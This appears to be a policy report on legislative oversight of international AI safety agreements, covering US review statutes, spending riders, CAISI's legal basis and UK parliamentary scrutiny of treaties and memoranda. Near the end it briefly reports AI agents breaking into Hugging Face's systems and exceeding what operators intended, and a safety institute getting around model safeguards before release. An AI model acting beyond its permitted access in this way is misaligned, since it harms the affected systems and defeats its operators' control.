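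The administration was apparently relying on an unpublished Justice Department opinion that some or all of the Act did not apply. The Congressional Research Service had raised what is probably the best argument for this position just before the text came out. The Act does not define "related to", so a mere promise to negotiate about nuclear matters later might fall outside it. Administration officials did call the memorandum a "framework" for a later agreement, according to a letter in which senior House Democrats Meeks, Smith and Himes asked Secretary of State Rubio when the administration would comply.

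That argument is hard to reconcile with the text, which includes commitments about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, agreed to leave its programme unchanged during the talks, and accepted at least the dilution of its enriched uranium under international supervision, though the method was still to be agreed.

The State Department did report the memorandum under the Case Act, which required no wait. By 13 July, Trump had ordered new strikes and told Congress that Iran had broken the memorandum by attacking commercial ships (Zengerle, 2026, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*). If the Treasury had observed the freeze, the deal would have collapsed before Iran received any relief from the oil sanctions. But Iran might have refused to sign on those terms.

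A review law can fail before any vote if the executive decides it does not apply. Members of Congress would have had trouble enforcing the Iran Act in court, since judges rarely let individual legislators sue when a president does not follow a statute.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The nearest AI equivalent is the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports sponsored by Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences to export advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern". Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution in that time, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

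The bill covers chips, so it would not make CAISI wait before signing a memorandum with a foreign institute. It also would not apply to the US-China incident channel or to a testing agreement with an AI developer.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, endorsed a post accusing the bill's supporters of trying to limit Trump's authority over chip exports, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The activist Laura Loomer claimed that the bill "hands veto power to Congress", and that Democrats could use it to allow sales to China. Neither of her claims fits the bill as introduced. Congress could only block licences, the Commerce Department would still have to grant them, and the president could veto a blocking resolution. Sacks's objection is fairer, because a 30-day wait and a public fight do limit what a president can offer in trade talks.

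The White House had defeated a related measure in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after Nvidia and the administration opposed it. In 2026 the Senate put its own version of AI OVERWATCH into the annual defence bill. By November the administration had added language on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres but had not endorsed the measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support for tighter controls grew that month.

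Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the measure in the final bill. The text was not yet public and neither house had voted on it. The measure Eastland described would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell range for at least 18 months. A ban needs no case-by-case review, so it was unclear whether the 30-day notice in Mast's bill had survived.

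Putting the review period in the defence bill may be a more useful idea for AI legislators than the review period itself. Trump could veto a separate bill with little political risk, but to block this provision he would have to veto a package that also raises military pay. The only veto Congress overrode in his first term was of a defence bill.

### Drafting a review period for AI safety agreements

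The trigger matters most because executive officials are the first to decide whether a law applies. The Iran Act covers every form of agreement but leaves "related to" undefined. An AI law would be harder to evade if it listed specific acts. For example, it could bar any agency from giving a foreign government an unreleased frontier model, its weights or the results of tests for dangerous abilities until 30 days after Congress has received the governing agreement. Officials would find it much harder to deny that CAISI had sent Beijing a test report than to deny that two matching fact sheets amount to an agreement with China.

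Listing the acts that must wait would also let most cooperation continue without delay. CAISI and UK AISI could still meet, compare published research and draft a memorandum. Congress could review a regular partnership once, when it begins, and skip the individual exchanges under it unless their scope grew. It should probably exempt CAISI's own tests of American models, since a wait would delay safety work that members want done.

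The waiting period could be counted in calendar days or *sitting days*, the days on which the chamber meets. Calendar days are predictable, but the executive can start the period just before a recess. Thirty sitting days could take months. A reasonable compromise is 30 calendar days or ten sitting days, whichever ends later, with days that have only a brief formal session not counted as sitting days. Even 30 days may be inconveniently long for an agreement about a model that a developer is about to release.

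A guaranteed vote has to cover both houses. The Saudi review provided a way to bring a resolution to the floor in the Senate but not in the House, and the committee stage took up half of the 90 days. In a 30-day review, a committee could have seven days, after which any member could call for a vote with limited debate. The law should also keep the review period from expiring while the resolution is with the president. The Iran Act does this by extending the freeze for 12 days after both houses pass a resolution of disapproval and for another ten after a veto.

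Some AI agreements will need an emergency waiver. If someone steals a dangerous model, or an AI agent is attacking hospitals in several countries, CAISI may have to share what it knows the same day. Trump used the 2019 waiver for 22 arms deals at once, which is a good reason to write this one narrowly. It could be limited to the information needed for a named incident, require written reasons within two days and lapse after 30 days unless Congress extended it. The lapse would stop an emergency exchange from becoming permanent, though it would not retrieve information already shared.

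The last choice is what happens if Congress doesn't act. Under the ordinary procedures of all three statutes, the executive can then proceed, and because the president can veto a resolution to block an agreement, the executive will nearly always be able to proceed even if Congress objects. This is acceptable for most sharing of test methods and results, where the main benefit of a review is that members see the terms early and can ask for changes. But giving a foreign government the weights of a frontier model is nearly irreversible. Congress could require its own approval for that, as it did for nuclear cooperation with India, and guarantee a vote so that an agreement fails because a majority rejects it, not because Congress runs out of time.

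## How to use statutes and spending to direct talks and joint research

Congress has more options before a review period starts than after, when negotiators have settled the text and the president has a reason to defend it. Before the review, it can authorise talks, name their subjects, require officials to report on progress, and fund the work or refuse to. These powers give it more influence over joint research than over diplomacy, because research costs far more.

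### What a research commitment promises

Governments that agree to study AI safety together usually promise some mix of staff, computing, data, access to models and the right to publish. An agency can provide some of these on its own, but it needs an appropriation, a change in the law or a company's consent to provide others.

| Promise | Does it need money? | Does it need legal authority or consent? |
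|---|---|---|
| Staff | Little for lending existing employees, more for new ones | A statute, if CAISI wants to exceed federal limits on pay or specialist hiring |
| Computing | Yes, often more than anything else | Usually not, once Congress has provided the money |
| Data | Little | Privacy, secrecy and export laws limit what officials can send abroad |
| Access to models | Little, apart from secure facilities | The developer's consent, since CAISI has no legal right to test a private model |
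| Publication | Almost none | Contracts with developers may forbid or delay it |

The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. An American promise to fund research for several years therefore usually depends on later votes in Congress.

Britain's Alignment Project, worth about £15 million, combines several of these promises. At launch, researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million of computing. A US agency copying this design would have to check that it could legally accept a company's contribution, because agencies generally need a statute that lets them add outside resources to the money Congress appropriates.

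An earlier US pledge was less secure. When the international network of AI institutes first met in November 2024, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years. The US pledged $3.8 million for one year, part of it for other AI work in developing countries. The US money came from USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed in July 2025. A committee that checked only the American institute's budget would have missed both the pledge and the risk to it.

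### The Wolf Amendment

In April 2011 Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds the science agencies, secured a spending rider. It barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using their money to "collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorised the activity. It also stopped NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. The House Appropriations Committee cited Chinese attempts to obtain information from American agencies and companies, as The Washington Times (2011) reported, and called Chinese firms "unsuitable partners" in space and science.

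OSTP defied the rider within a month. Between 6 and 10 May, its director, John Holdren, took part in two sets of talks with Chinese officials in Washington, and the office hosted a dinner for them. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, put the cost at $3,500, including nine employees' time.

In *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011), the Justice Department defended the administration by arguing that the president alone decides when the United States negotiates, what it discusses and who represents it. The department said Congress could not take those choices away by attaching a condition to money it had otherwise provided. It extended this protection to preparation and hospitality, including staff briefings, translation, meals and small gifts.

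It accepted that Congress could restrict how agencies carry out a negotiated agreement and could change the agreement's legal effects at home. If OSTP had agreed on energy-efficiency benchmarks with China, for example, Congress could refuse to pay for OSTP to join a conference on how American businesses should meet them. But Congress could not stop OSTP from preparing for the next round of talks by studying whether the agreement was working.

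On this reasoning, Congress could not prevent officials from discussing AI incidents with China but could refuse to fund a joint testing laboratory. An exchange of test results is harder to classify. The administration would call it part of the talks, and Congress could reasonably answer that the talks were over and officials were now carrying out what they had agreed.

Wolf asked GAO to look into the May meetings. In October 2011, GAO found that OSTP had violated both the rider and the Antideficiency Act by spending money that Congress had made unavailable for that purpose. GAO did not decide whether the rider was constitutional, because it applies laws as written unless a federal court has ruled against them, and it knew of no court that had considered the rider.

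After the finding, Wolf asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account", according to SpaceNews. The request was unlikely to succeed because the department had advised OSTP that it could attend. Congress responded more effectively in its next spending law, which cut OSTP's budget by about a third.

Congress has repeated the rider in later spending laws but added an exception. NASA or OSTP can go ahead with an activity if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology or information with national or economic security implications, and that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. In recent versions, the agency must send the certification to the appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity, with the purpose, agenda, main participants,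 place and time. This gives the committees a month to object, though their approval isn't required.

The rider has discouraged most, but not all, direct cooperation between NASA and China. In 2021 NASA obtained orbital data from China to keep the two countries' spacecraft from colliding at Mars. In 2023 it allowed American researchers it funded to apply for lunar samples brought back by a Chinese mission. The rider has also made officials too cautious. In 2013 a NASA centre turned Chinese scientists away from an astronomy conference, and Wolf himself had to explain that the rider did not cover individuals at a multilateral meeting.

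The Mars exchange is an encouraging precedent for sharing AI incident data because it covered a narrow set of facts that both countries needed to avoid an accident. But "no risk" is a poor standard for AI testing, since an official could hardly certify that a discussion of how to test models for hacking skills would teach the other side nothing useful. Congress would do better to let officials weigh a small risk against the benefit and explain their decision in writing.

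The rider names OSTP but not the Treasury, the State Department or CAISI, so it does not restrict the dialogue that Bessent leads. It could restrict the three senior CAISI officials whom the White House reportedly planned to move. If Congress keeps the rider in force, any who became OSTP employees would need a certification for joint work with China that requires none at the Commerce Department.

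### How far can Congress direct diplomacy?

The Supreme Court considered a similar claim of presidential power in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). A 2002 law let US citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded on their passports as their place of birth. The State Department refused to do this for Menachem Zivotofsky, a boy born there to American parents, because the United States did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court sided with the department, holding that only the president can decide which foreign states and territorial claims the United States recognises, so Congress could not make the Secretary of State contradict that decision in a passport.

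The administration had asked for much more, including exclusive authority over diplomatic relations in general. The majority declined to accept such a broad power and wrote that Congress's ordinary checks still apply in foreign affairs. But it also described the president as having the sole power to negotiate treaties. Lawyers for both branches can quote the opinion, and it does not settle whether the Wolf Amendment can limit talks on science.

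A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that Congress cannot make the president negotiate. It refused to enforce a provision of a 1989 law that told the Secretary of State to begin talks on protecting sea turtles with countries whose shrimp fleets were killing them. The same law also restricted shrimp imports from countries without adequate protection for turtles, which put financial pressure on shrimp exporters, and another court later enforced that restriction.

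Several points are still in dispute:

- **Refusing money altogether.** The Justice Department's 2011 opinion covered only conditions on money that Congress had otherwise appropriated. Congress is probably on firmer ground if it gives an office no money for a programme than if it funds the office and forbids it to talk to one country.
- **Advance notice.** In 2020 the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not require 120 days' notice before the president withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed reconnaissance flights over member countries. The executive could object to advance notice of an AI agreement on similar grounds, though a short notice period would interfere less with diplomacy.
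- **Progress reports.** Congress has a good claim to know how officials spend public money. Presidents have a reasonable claim to keep a negotiating position confidential until the talks end, and no clear line separates the two.

Congress has avoided much of this argument in trade policy by offering the president something in return. A 2015 law set objectives for trade negotiators and required the president to give 90 days' notice before talks began and to consult Congress regularly. In exchange, Congress promised to vote, without amendments, on the legislation needed to carry out each agreement. A president who ignored the conditions risked losing that vote. The arrangement expired in 2021, but a similar one would suit an AI agreement that needs new legislation, such as a general duty on companies to report incidents. It would give Congress little influence over an agreement that officials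 could carry out under existing law.

### The US-China science agreement

The United States and China signed a binding executive agreement on science and technology in 1979. It names OSTP as the American coordinator, sets up a joint commission and lets agencies make more detailed arrangements on funding and intellectual property. The Justice Department noted that by 2011 those arrangements covered subjects as varied as agriculture, health and nuclear safety.

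The agreement originally ran for five years, and the two governments kept extending it. Members of Congress could object as each expiry date approached, but they had no vote on extending it. In June 2023, Republicans on the House select committee on China urged the Biden administration to let the agreement lapse that August. The administration extended it twice, by six months each time, while it negotiated new terms.

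The US-China science agreement lapsed in August 2024. That September the House passed a bill from Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican. It would have required the State Department to send Congress the text of any new or renewed science agreement with China in advance, with a justification and a risk assessment. The bill had not become law by 13 December, when the two governments renewed the agreement for five years. The Biden administration had five weeks left in office, and the renewal would run beyond its successor's term.

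Critics still got much of what they wanted. The renewed agreement covers only basic research, excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI, and adds protections for researchers and rules on reciprocal data sharing. Pressure from Congress probably contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the administration's own security concerns.

The 2024 terms do not clearly provide for joint research with China on frontier models, so officials who want to do it would need a new arrangement or an amendment. Congress could require notice of either, and it should define research broadly enough that officials could not avoid the requirement by calling the work a dialogue.

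### The Liccardo-Kiley proposal

On 22 September 2026, three days before the White House announced its AI dialogue with China, California representatives Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, an independent, proposed a law to shape such talks. Liccardo's office announced in a press release carried by Targeted News Service that they would introduce the bill that day. IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* describes the bill's main provisions.

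The bill would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding safeguards that each country could verify. The talks would concentrate on four risks: loss of human control over AI systems, failure to keep systems aligned with their intended purposes, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and major cybersecurity dangers. The safeguards would cover model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and ways to check compliance. The two governments would also set up a hotline.

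If the sea turtle ruling is right, no court would make an unwilling president open these talks. This matters less while the administration is already talking to China. Officials would have a public list of what Congress expected, and committees could ask them about each item.

Congress has much clearer authority over another part of the bill, which would remove legal barriers to narrowly defined discussions between American AI safety experts and their Chinese counterparts. IANS does not name the barriers. Export controls are probably one of them, because they can cover technical information that an American gives a foreign expert in conversation. Congress can amend those laws, and removing a barrier doesn't force the president to negotiate.

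The bill would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, ten times its current annual budget. The centre would bring together experts from companies, universities and civil society to develop common standards for testing, evaluation and verification. This work could be useful even if the diplomacy failed, because CAISI needs better tests for American models too.

Participants could not share proprietary intellectual property, sensitive cybersecurity or national security information, or anything that would help with distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). These limits partly address a concern raised by Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, who told Semafor's *Debatable* in May that talks with China would probably involve intellectual property theft.

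If officials read the limits strictly, though, they could prevent some of the work the bill is meant to fund. Experts cannot design a good test of whether a model can break into a computer network without discussing how break-ins work. The bill would be more practical if it named an official who could approve sharing a particular test method and required a written record of each decision.

The State and Commerce departments would have to update Congress on the negotiations every month. The Case Act requires no comparable updates before officials sign an agreement. But a vague requirement for "updates" could lead to more of the boilerplate found in the State Department's Case Act reports. Congress could ask for the date of each meeting, the agencies present, the subjects covered and the types of information each side provided. Those facts would reveal little about the American negotiating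 position.

### Asking the executive to negotiate

The two letters that Democrats sent before the September summit show how hard it is to influence talks at the last minute. Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee published theirs six days before the summit's planned start. Its four aims were shared safety standards and red lines, a standing channel for emergencies, limits on the spread of advanced capabilities to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers.

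The summit produced the emergency channel but no red lines. In May, Bessent had already described the third aim as a purpose of the talks, saying they would look for ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

The 17 senators wrote on 23 September, the day before the summit was due to begin. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, they asked for rules for development and testing, human control over autonomous systems, and technology that could verify each side's compliance. Verification takes months of technical work, so it had no realistic chance of being added to the summit's results. The senators would have had more influence if they had written in May, when Bessent first described the planned talks, or had addressed their letter to the next round.

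The Democrats who signed the two letters might also have found Republican support. Semafor reported in May that James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, favoured talks with China aimed at some kind of international agreement. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted to see the details first. Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was wary, so the disagreement did not follow party lines. But because only Democrats signed the letters, a Republican White House could ignore them more easily.

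Senator Maria Cantwell returned to the subject on 7 October with an AI governance plan that included a secure crisis channel to Beijing, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. The White House had announced a channel twelve days earlier, but her proposal could still be worthwhile as legislation because Congress could fund the channel's staff, make one office responsible for it and require a yearly report on its use.

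A future letter would have more influence if legislators offered something in return. An appropriator could offer money for technical staff if officials include verification in the talks. A committee chair could promise a hearing on the legislation that an incident channel needs.

### A permanent basis for CAISI

CAISI would do much of the technical work under these proposals, but no statute establishes it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre in its present form, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes. A secretary can rename, reorganise or shrink it without a vote in Congress. A foreign institute planning a long project therefore has to consider whether its American partner will last.

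A statute would also help Congress oversee CAISI's agreements. If Congress expressly authorized CAISI to work with foreign institutes, committees could check each arrangement against the statute, and Congress could change the statute if it disliked the results.

The main Senate proposal is the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats, including Cantwell, introduced in February. It would establish CAISI in law and give the director of NIST, its parent agency, 90 days to set it up. The centre would coordinate with "counterpart international institutions, partners, and allies" on research and testing standards, and build test environments with allies and partners. This wording clearly covers work with UK AISI, but it is much less clear whether a Chinese laboratory counts as a "counterpart". Congress should decide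 that itself instead of leaving it to CAISI's lawyers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorise CAISI to work on standards with other countries' safety institutes (Rep. Foushee's office, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June. An amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added the task of assessing trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves (House Science Committee Republicans).

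Members agreed on the centre's purpose more easily than on its budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. An earlier bill he had supported with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, provided $10 million, according to the advocacy group ARI.

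These figures are authorisations, which permit spending, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately. Lieu told Axios (2025) that if Congress funded the institute and told the executive to run it, the executive would have to comply. The law generally supports him, because a 1974 statute limits the president's power to withhold appropriated money. But in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration keep about $4 billion in foreign aid frozen while a lawsuit continued, so an appropriation is a weaker guarantee than it used to be.

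Congress gave CAISI "up to" $10 million for 2026, which sets a maximum but no minimum. If members want to make sure joint research goes ahead, they should write "not less than" in the appropriation and name the research.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a larger CAISI in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years. CAISI's authority would end three years after enactment, according to Roll Call. An expiry date makes Congress reconsider the centre, but it could discourage partners from starting a five-year study. Congress could reduce that problem by letting CAISI finish projects already under way.

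The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. In late November, House Republicans still aimed to pass the legislation before Democrats take control on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti.

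The sponsors' partnership was under strain by then. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the part of the package with safety rules for the most powerful models, and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal rules. The original draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models, and that provision drew more opposition than any other.

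Although nobody on the Science Committee voted against CAISI's legal basis, it has become tied to the dispute over state law. The House could pass the AI Security and Innovation Act separately and leave that dispute for later. If neither chamber's bill becomes law before 3 January, both will lapse, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and Democrats will decide when to take them up.

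## How the UK Parliament scrutinises treaties and memoranda

The British Parliament can delay a treaty, but it has no formal role in approving a memorandum of understanding. Nearly all of Britain's commitments on testing AI models are in memoranda and other voluntary arrangements. Ministers decide whether to tell Parliament about these, and Britain has no equivalent of the Case Act to make them hand over the texts.

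### The 2010 Act, step by step

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 applies to treaties that the government must ratify, meaning formally confirm after signing. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* describes the procedure:

1. The government lays the treaty before both Houses, with a note explaining it.
2. It waits 21 sitting days, counting only days on which both Houses meet.
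3. If neither House votes against ratification in that time, the government can ratify.
4. If only the House of Lords votes against, the government can still ratify once it has laid a statement of its reasons.
5. If the House of Commons votes against, the same statement starts another 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can object again. The Act sets no limit on how often it can do so.

A minister can extend the period or, in exceptional cases, ratify without it. Recesses can also lengthen it. The government laid its treaty with the EU on Gibraltar on 14 July 2026, and the committee examining it still expected to question a minister in September, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle.

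The Commons has never voted against a treaty under the Act. The Foreign Office minister Catherine West told a House of Lords committee that, as of June 2025, the Commons had never debated a motion to do so (International Agreements Committee, *Review of treaty scrutiny*, 2025). The Lords has objected once, in January 2024, to the treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda (Goldsmith, *Treaty scrutiny*, 2025). The government ratified that treaty three months later.

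West thought it odd to call the Commons' power insufficient when MPs had never tried it. But MPs need time in the chamber to use it, and the government controls most of that time. The government refused the opposition's request for a debate on the 2025 treaty giving Mauritius sovereignty over the Chagos Islands. The Conservative peer Lord Callanan complained about the refusal in a debate recorded in Hansard, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). In 1924 the minister Arthur Ponsonby had promised to find time for a debate whenever another party formally asked for one, and a minister gave a similar assurance in 2010. Callanan asked whether the government still considered itself bound by the promise. Baroness Chapman, the Foreign Office minister, said only that she did not know why the Chagos debate had not taken place.

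The International Agreements Committee, which the Lords set up in 2020 to examine treaties, is also short of time. It had just over three weeks to report on the Chagos treaty, and it once had to report without taking any evidence. It gets three to four months for free trade agreements because the government shares the text soon after signing. The committee wanted ministers to grant one further 21-day period whenever it gave good reasons, unless they had a compelling reason to refuse. Chapman (2026) rejected that presumption in a letter of 11 May but promised to explain any refusal.

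Ministers would have to follow this procedure before ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the UK signed in September 2024. None of the UK's agreements with the United States on AI testing has gone through the procedure.

### Why memoranda fall outside the Act

A memorandum creates no legal obligation, so the government has nothing to ratify. Naomi Davey, a Foreign Office legal director, told the International Agreements Committee that officials choose between a treaty and a memorandum by asking whether the commitments need to be legally binding. When Lord Goldsmith, then the committee's chair, asked whether anyone also considers that a binding version would bring scrutiny, Davey said she had never heard anyone ask that.

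Goldsmith was not convinced, and in March 2026 he told peers, citing Commons Library research, that the Home Office often uses non-binding arrangements to remove migrants. The Rwanda scheme began as a memorandum, and the Lords could vote on it under the Act only because the government later replaced the memorandum with a treaty.

The government's commitments to disclose memoranda are loose. In *Treaties*, a written answer from April, Chapman (2026) said that ministers may need to bring memoranda to Parliament's attention when they raise "questions of public importance". She added that some must stay confidential because of their content or the other side's wishes. According to Davey, the government normally publishes on its website those that contain significant policy commitments.

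Nobody in government can easily check whether departments do this. Malhotra (2026) said in a May answer, *Treaties*, that any department can negotiate a memorandum and that the Foreign Office keeps no central list. Chapman, who had been a Foreign Office minister for almost two years, told peers in March, "I do not even know how many I have signed". The American reporting system has many faults, but auditors could at least use it to count the instruments that departments had reported.

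The two sides also disagree about what earlier governments promised. In 1924 Ponsonby promised to tell the Commons about serious commitments even if no formal document existed. In a 2022 letter quoted in Hansard (2022), a minister denied that any convention had ever required the government to publish non-binding arrangements "routinely" or submit them for scrutiny. Lord Kerr, a former ambassador, replied in Hansard's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022) that the committee had never claimed otherwise. He said that embassies and ministries exchange many papers about matters such as the privileges of visiting staff, and that he did not want to see them all.

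In September 2025 the Lords committee asked for a central registry of significant non-binding instruments and for their texts to be sent to Parliament, according to Wired-Gov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025). Wired-Gov reported in 2024 that a Commons committee had wanted a public repository of every such instrument. The government told the Lords committee that it would treat non-binding instruments like its other significant policy commitments and give Parliament "appropriate and timely information". The Liberal Democrat peer Lord German replied that giving Parliament information is not the same as allowing it to scrutinise the instruments.

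### Should memoranda stay informal?

Ministers argue that Britain needs to act quickly and present a single position abroad, and that a required vote could limit what negotiators can offer. Davey added that a memorandum isn't ratified, so Parliament has no natural moment to intervene as it does with a treaty. Other committees can examine the policy in a memorandum as they would any other policy. The Conservative front bench also opposes fundamental reform, so a change of government might not alter much.

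The committee objects that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form, which ministers choose, rather than its importance. Ministers often say that Parliament can examine a treaty again when it passes the legislation to implement it. Goldsmith thought this was never a full substitute. Many memoranda also need no legislation. Several peers thought stronger scrutiny would help British negotiators too, because they could tell the other side that Parliament would not accept a demand.

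Lord Hannay, a member of the committee, asked Davey whether Britain could copy the Case Act, which requires disclosure but no vote. She said the existing balance was right. Her answer would be a persuasive objection to voting on every memorandum, but not to a registry, which would neither delay agreements nor weaken Britain's negotiating position. Chapman suggested that counting existing instruments might take too long. That is a fair reason not to record them retrospectively, but departments could start recording new ones immediately.

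Deciding which instruments are significant would be the hard part. Chapman told peers that these instruments are "not about new policy", and a department that took this view could leave an AI testing agreement off the list by treating it as a continuation of existing work. Hannay asked the government to publish the criteria it uses to decide when the 2010 Act applies, and a registry would need similar criteria.

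### What Parliament learned about the AI agreements

Ministers signed the 2024 memorandum with the US institute on 1 April, during the Commons' Easter recess. MPs did not return until 15 April, so the technology secretary's statement to them came at least two weeks after the signing. Parliament therefore learned of the memorandum too late to influence it, and had only the official summary to rely on.

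The UK and US governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, two days after the Commons had risen for the party conferences. The full text was public, so MPs had more information than in 2024, but they could not question ministers in the chamber until 13 October.

Members of the International Agreements Committee had anticipated a gap of this kind. In June 2025 Hannay told West that splitting a US trade deal into sectoral agreements, which do not get the extra time given to free trade agreements, looked like "a carefully constructed loophole". West pointed out that the chief negotiator had briefed the committee, but the briefing was off the record, so the committee could not use it in a report. The Technology Prosperity Deal is even further removed from scrutiny under the 2010 Act than the agreements Hannay had in mind, because it is not binding.

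**Memoranda with developers.** The government signed and published memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They provide for cooperation in broad terms and do not oblige either company to submit a model for testing. A written statement from UK Parliament on UK AISI's new remit told MPs that AISI's work depended on partnerships with frontier companies. AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a written answer by Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. MPs can gauge from that figure how much testing AISI does, but not the terms on which companies allow it.

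In September 2026 Parliament learned that these arrangements do not guarantee AISI access to new models before release. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. After the Financial Times first reported this, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

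The likely explanation is that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, and a US official described it as the policy for every new frontier model. Both the 2024 memorandum and the Technology Prosperity Deal promised close cooperation on testing, but neither gave Britain a legal right to object.

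On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this access would continue but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

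A similar gap came up in 2024, when, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised reports that AISI could not get some models before release, even though developers had promised access at the Bletchley summit. Access also does not give AISI control over a release. In June 2026 a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models before their launch and that the company had released one anyway. In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister confirmed only that AISI had tested both models.

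### The tools that remain

Select committees have obtained the most information from the government on AI. De Zoete's letter put the loss of Mythos 5.1 on the parliamentary record within weeks. Developers told Byrne's hearings that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

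Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. She asked what incidents companies have to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She set a two-week deadline and said she would publish the reply, which is a good approach because an evasive answer would also become public.

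The next working day, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* about a series of cases in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including some that AISI itself had reported. Onwurah's letter is very unlikely to have prompted the statement so quickly, but it gave her committee specific questions to press the minister to answer.

The Liaison Committee, made up mostly of select committee chairs, questions the prime minister. Andy Burnham appeared before it on 30 November and asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Parliament could then read advice that would normally have stayed inside government.

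**Written questions** can come from any member of either House. They work best on matters of fact, such as whether the Foreign Office keeps a list, and badly on future policy. When members asked in July and October 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers or binding regulatory functions, both Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, responded by restating the policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. An MP writing in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* had asked when a consultation on frontier AI would appear and received much the same paragraph, with no date. A better question would be how many models developers had declined to submit in the past year, because a minister would have to answer it or visibly refuse.

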